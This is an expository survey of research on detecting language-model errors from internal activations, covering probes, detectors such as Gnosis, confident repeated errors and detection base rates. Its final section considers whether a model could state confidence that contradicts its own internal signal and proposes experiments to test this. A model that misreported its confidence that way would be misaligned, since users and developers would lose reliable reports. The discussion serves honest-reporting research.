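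The team also gave a classifier what the logit lens shows at each layer, including the entropy of the predictions. On trivia, its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85, compared with 0.51 to 0.78 for the models' stated confidence in their own answers. Entropy and a closely related measure at the final layer were among the most useful inputs. Many of these mistakes were therefore recognizable as guesses from the output probabilities, though not from the text alone. Still, a classifier that used only the earlier layers did better than one that used only the last, so the output probabilities did not contain all the useful information.

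The strongest results come from Gnosis, a detector that Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) describe in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*. It takes the last layer's activations at every token and the attention patterns of every head, and compresses them to a fixed size. About 5 million trained parameters turn the result into a probability that the answer is right, and the model stays unchanged. Across four models, the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.89 on trivia, compared with 0.63 to 0.79 for the average token probability. It was 0.85 to 0.96 on competition mathematics and 0.74 to 0.82 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that Gnosis was not trained on. Like the forecasting probes, Gnosis can be used before the reasoning ends, and it did nearly as well as its best with only 40% of a response.

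A detector could score well on the mathematics test without noticing any mistakes, because the test combined several competitions of different difficulty. Recognising problems from the harder ones would be enough to beat chance. Ghasemabadi and Niu also do not compare Gnosis with repeated sampling. A model can reach different answers when it reasons through the same problem again, so some of the mistakes that Gnosis catches could be guesses that repeated sampling would also reveal.

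### A model that answers the unanswerable

The gap between a model's activations and its behaviour looks widest in a 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which used 2,338 questions with known answers and 1,031 unanswerable ones. A linear probe on layer 15 activations at the last token before the response distinguished the two groups with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 97.4%. But the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

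According to the published counts, the model also declined 27% of the answerable questions, so its refusals did not follow answerability at all. Among the unanswerable questions, those it answered looked slightly more unanswerable in its activations than those it declined. Whatever the probe detects does not seem to control whether the model abstains.

It is less clear that the probe detects ignorance. The answerable questions came from existing trivia collections, while the unanswerable ones, written by other researchers, asked for opinions, predictions or the outcomes of hypothetical events. The two kinds differ in wording and subject, and a model can represent that difference without representing anything about what it knows. Answering an opinion question is also not necessarily guessing. A stricter test would use factual questions of the same form, only some of which the model can answer.

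### Do probes recognise guessing in general?

Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truthfulness for different skills. If models had one general signal for guessing, a probe trained on trivia should also work on mathematics. The team trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most did better than chance, but rarely better than a measure computed from the logits alone. The scoring was also generous, because it counted a probe that ranked the answers backwards as a success. Transfer worked best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

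Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, found much the same with 16 datasets. A direction learned on one dataset was often close to useless on another, though directions learned on three sets of mathematical word problems worked across all three. They measured accuracy, which can understate transfer. A probe trained on easy questions may set its cut-off so that it predicts a wrong answer to every hard question. Its accuracy would then be poor even if it still ranked the answers well. Orgad and colleagues used AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, so their result is the stronger evidence.

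Gnosis can transfer between models of the same family. A version trained on a 1.7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.93 on the mathematical answers of a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, close to the 0.96 of a version trained on the larger model itself. It works less well on unrelated models, or on those that write in a different style. Anyone who relies on such a detector therefore has to test it on the model and the kind of question they will use it for.

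### Certain and wrong, despite knowing better

A model can be confidently wrong about a question it answers correctly in other circumstances. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected such cases in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They selected questions that a model got right six times out of six, then asked them again after a short introduction in which either a child asks for help with a school project or two students prepare for a test. For the questions the model now got wrong, they measured its certainty using token probabilities and semantic entropy.

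Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Assistant training made the problem worse. About a fifth of the errors had a probability above 0.5 in the original Mistral 7B and above 0.9 in its assistant version. Confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions when the introduction changed. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a confident error under either introduction had one under both, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

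In the version with the two students, Alice is the smarter one, Bob only needs to pass, and the model supplies Bob's answers. A high probability could therefore mean that the model is confident about what a mediocre student would say, rather than about the fact. The child's introduction is less open to this reading, and it also produced confident errors.

These errors may be hidden guesses, since the model has the right answer somewhere in its weights. Simhi and colleagues tested only measures based on the model's outputs, so their experiment doesn't show whether a probe would have caught the errors, or whether the introduction changed the model's recall so thoroughly that nothing inside the model marked them.

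Other results suggest that a model's internal states show little sign of many confident errors. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe to pick out questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer at least half the time, its AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. For questions on which the model gives more than ten different answers, it was 0.84 to 0.90. The probe had to distinguish each type from all the others, including other kinds of error, so these figures don't directly measure error detection. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and much less whether the result is true.

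*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that all four types of error detector it tested worked poorly when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Larger models make fewer inconsistent errors, but they repeat the same wrong answer at least as often as smaller models do. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be the repeated ones, which are hardest to detect. Adding a second model's activations improved detection considerably, because different models often repeat different errors. This can't help when both models learned the same error from the same texts.

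### Why reading more does not always help

These detectors read different parts of the same computation. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, put those parts in order:

component updates → hidden states → token probabilities → meanings

"Hidden state" is another name for the residual stream at one position. Each item in the chain determines the next, and each step discards information. The hidden state is a sum, so it doesn't show what each component added. The final normalisation removes the hidden state's length before the token probabilities are computed. Grouping answers by meaning discards differences in wording, such as between "10 cents" and "$0.10".

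Suppose two hidden states lead to the same token probabilities, but one goes with a right answer and the other with a wrong one. No detector that reads only the probabilities can distinguish them, but one that reads the hidden states might. A hidden guess is an error of this kind. For an unmarked error, there is nothing even in the component updates that a detector could learn to recognise.

Liang and colleagues then measured the loss at each step in practice. They trained simple classifiers to predict correctness, starting with the meanings of 20 sampled answers and adding the other information step by step. The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. PopQA is a set of factual questions about people, places and works.

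| What the classifier reads | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Also hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Also component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The gains were mostly smaller in the two other models. On PopQA, adding the component updates made the predictions slightly worse. This doesn't contradict the ordering, because the ordering applies to an ideal detector, which can ignore information it doesn't need. A real detector has to learn what to ignore from a limited number of marked answers, and among thousands of irrelevant numbers, some will correlate with the errors by chance. The information may also be in a form that a simple classifier can't use.

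Extra information can also be redundant. The team isolated the part of the hidden state that has only a weak effect on the logits. A probe could predict correctness well from this part alone, but adding this part to the rest of the hidden state improved the predictions very little.

Hidden states helped most on the errors where the model was most confident, which is where we would expect to find hidden guesses. All the classifiers scored lower as the team restricted the test to more confident answers, partly because the measure used for this comparison drops whenever errors become rarer, even if the detector is just as good.

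### How small a push changes the answer?

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*. Instead of reading a signal from the activations, they disturb them and see how easily the answer changes. They use the Jacobian lens, which assigns each token a direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token later. Just before the model answers, they find the token that this lens most often ranks first in the last ten layers. They then push all ten layers towards or away from that token:

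h′ = h + α · (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) · v

Here *v* is the token's direction, and an α of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as the residual stream. They increase the size of α in steps of 0.01, in both directions, until the meaning of the answer changes. That size is the *causal robustness margin*.

Right answers had larger average margins than wrong ones in all 15 combinations of three models and five datasets. For Qwen on TriviaQA, for example, the average was 0.086 for right answers and 0.033 for wrong ones. The margin detected errors with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.75, without any training on answers labeled right or wrong.

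The margin is likely to overlap somewhat with the answer probability, since it takes a larger push to overturn an answer that leads its rival by five logit points than one that leads by one. The margin did tend to be larger when the entropy of the output was low. Combining it with the agreement among ten sampled answers always raised the AUROC, for example from 0.65 to 0.75 for Gemma on TriviaQA. Combining it with the token probabilities usually helped less, and on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, it made the predictions of all three models slightly worse.

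A large margin shows that an answer is stable, not that it is true. The clearest example is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In Qwen and Gemma, wrong answers on TruthfulQA had larger average margins than right answers on any of the other four datasets. The comparison is imperfect, because Komanduri and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the meaning had changed on TruthfulQA, but matched the text on the short-answer datasets. Still, the result would be expected if the models encode these misconceptions as firmly as facts. Disturbing an answer is no better than reading the activations at exposing an unmarked error.

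### How often is a flag right?

A user can't judge how far to trust a warning from an AUROC alone, because that also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It flags 240 wrong answers and 140 right ones, so 63% of the 380 flagged answers are wrong. Of the 620 unflagged answers, 60 are wrong, or about 10%.

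This would be a good detector by the standards of this research. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.88, near the top of what Gnosis achieves on trivia. With a better model that gets only 50 of the 1,000 answers wrong, the same detector flags 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones. Only 17% of the answers it flags are then wrong, although the detector is no worse than before.

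The detector also misses unmarked errors more often than other errors, because it can't distinguish them from right answers. Suppose 60 of the 300 wrong answers are unmarked. The detector flags 20% of these, the same rate as for right answers, so it catches 12 and misses 48. To catch 80% of all errors, it has to find 228 of the other 240, which leaves 12 missed. Four fifths of the errors it misses are then unmarked, and users may trust these wrong answers more than before because they have passed a check.

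### When is a confident guess dishonest?

Someone who says "I'm certain" while believing the answer is a guess is being dishonest, but someone who says it and is sincerely mistaken is not. Knowing that a language model's stated confidence was too high isn't enough to tell which of these it resembles. The model may have had no signal that the answer was doubtful, had one in a form that the process generating the report could not use, or had one available for the report and contradicted it. Only the last case resembles lying. In the other two, the model isn't concealing anything, though it can mislead a user just as badly, and a developer who knows about the problem and still presents the stated confidence as reliable may well be at fault.

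It is hard to prove that a model has no internal signal that its answer is wrong, because a better probe might find one. The case is stronger if several kinds of detector, trained on plenty of data, all fail to separate right from wrong answers to questions of the same type and difficulty. Mistakes that a model repeats identically come closest to meeting this standard at present.

To find out whether a model can use an internal signal when it reports its confidence, researchers could patch only that signal from one question into another and see whether the stated confidence changes. If it never changes, however the request is worded, the model probably can't use the signal in its report. Miao and Ungar's results suggest this for the models they studied, since the directions that best predicted accuracy predicted almost nothing about stated confidence. But when Ferrando and colleagues strengthened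 the feature for unknown names, a model declined to answer, so at least one signal of ignorance can affect what a model says. Better reports after further training would be weaker evidence that a signal was already available, because the training may have created the connection.

A model that reports against its internal signal would give different confidence ratings in different situations, even when the signal is the same. To test for this, an experimenter could keep the question and answer fixed and ask for a rating twice, once where overconfidence is penalized and once where a confident reply earns approval. If the signal stayed the same but the rating tracked it only in the first situation, the model could evidently use the signal, and something about the second situation overrode it. The case would be stronger if the model also looked up the answer when given the chance, while telling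 the user that it was sure. The experimenter would still have to rule out that the request had prompted the model to play a confident character.

A model's stated confidence can also disagree with a correctness signal for a more innocent reason. If stated confidence mostly expresses readiness to commit to an answer, a model that says "95%" and then stands by its answer has reported that readiness accurately, but the user has misread the number as the chance that the answer is correct.

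A signal that a probe can decode may reflect only the type of question, and the model may not use it. The probe's 97.4% in Llama therefore does not show that the model knew it was guessing when it answered the unanswerable questions. Similarly, a blood test can show that someone is ill without showing that the person knew and kept quiet about it. To show that the model knew, someone would have to change the signal and find that the model's reports of its own ignorance changed with it.
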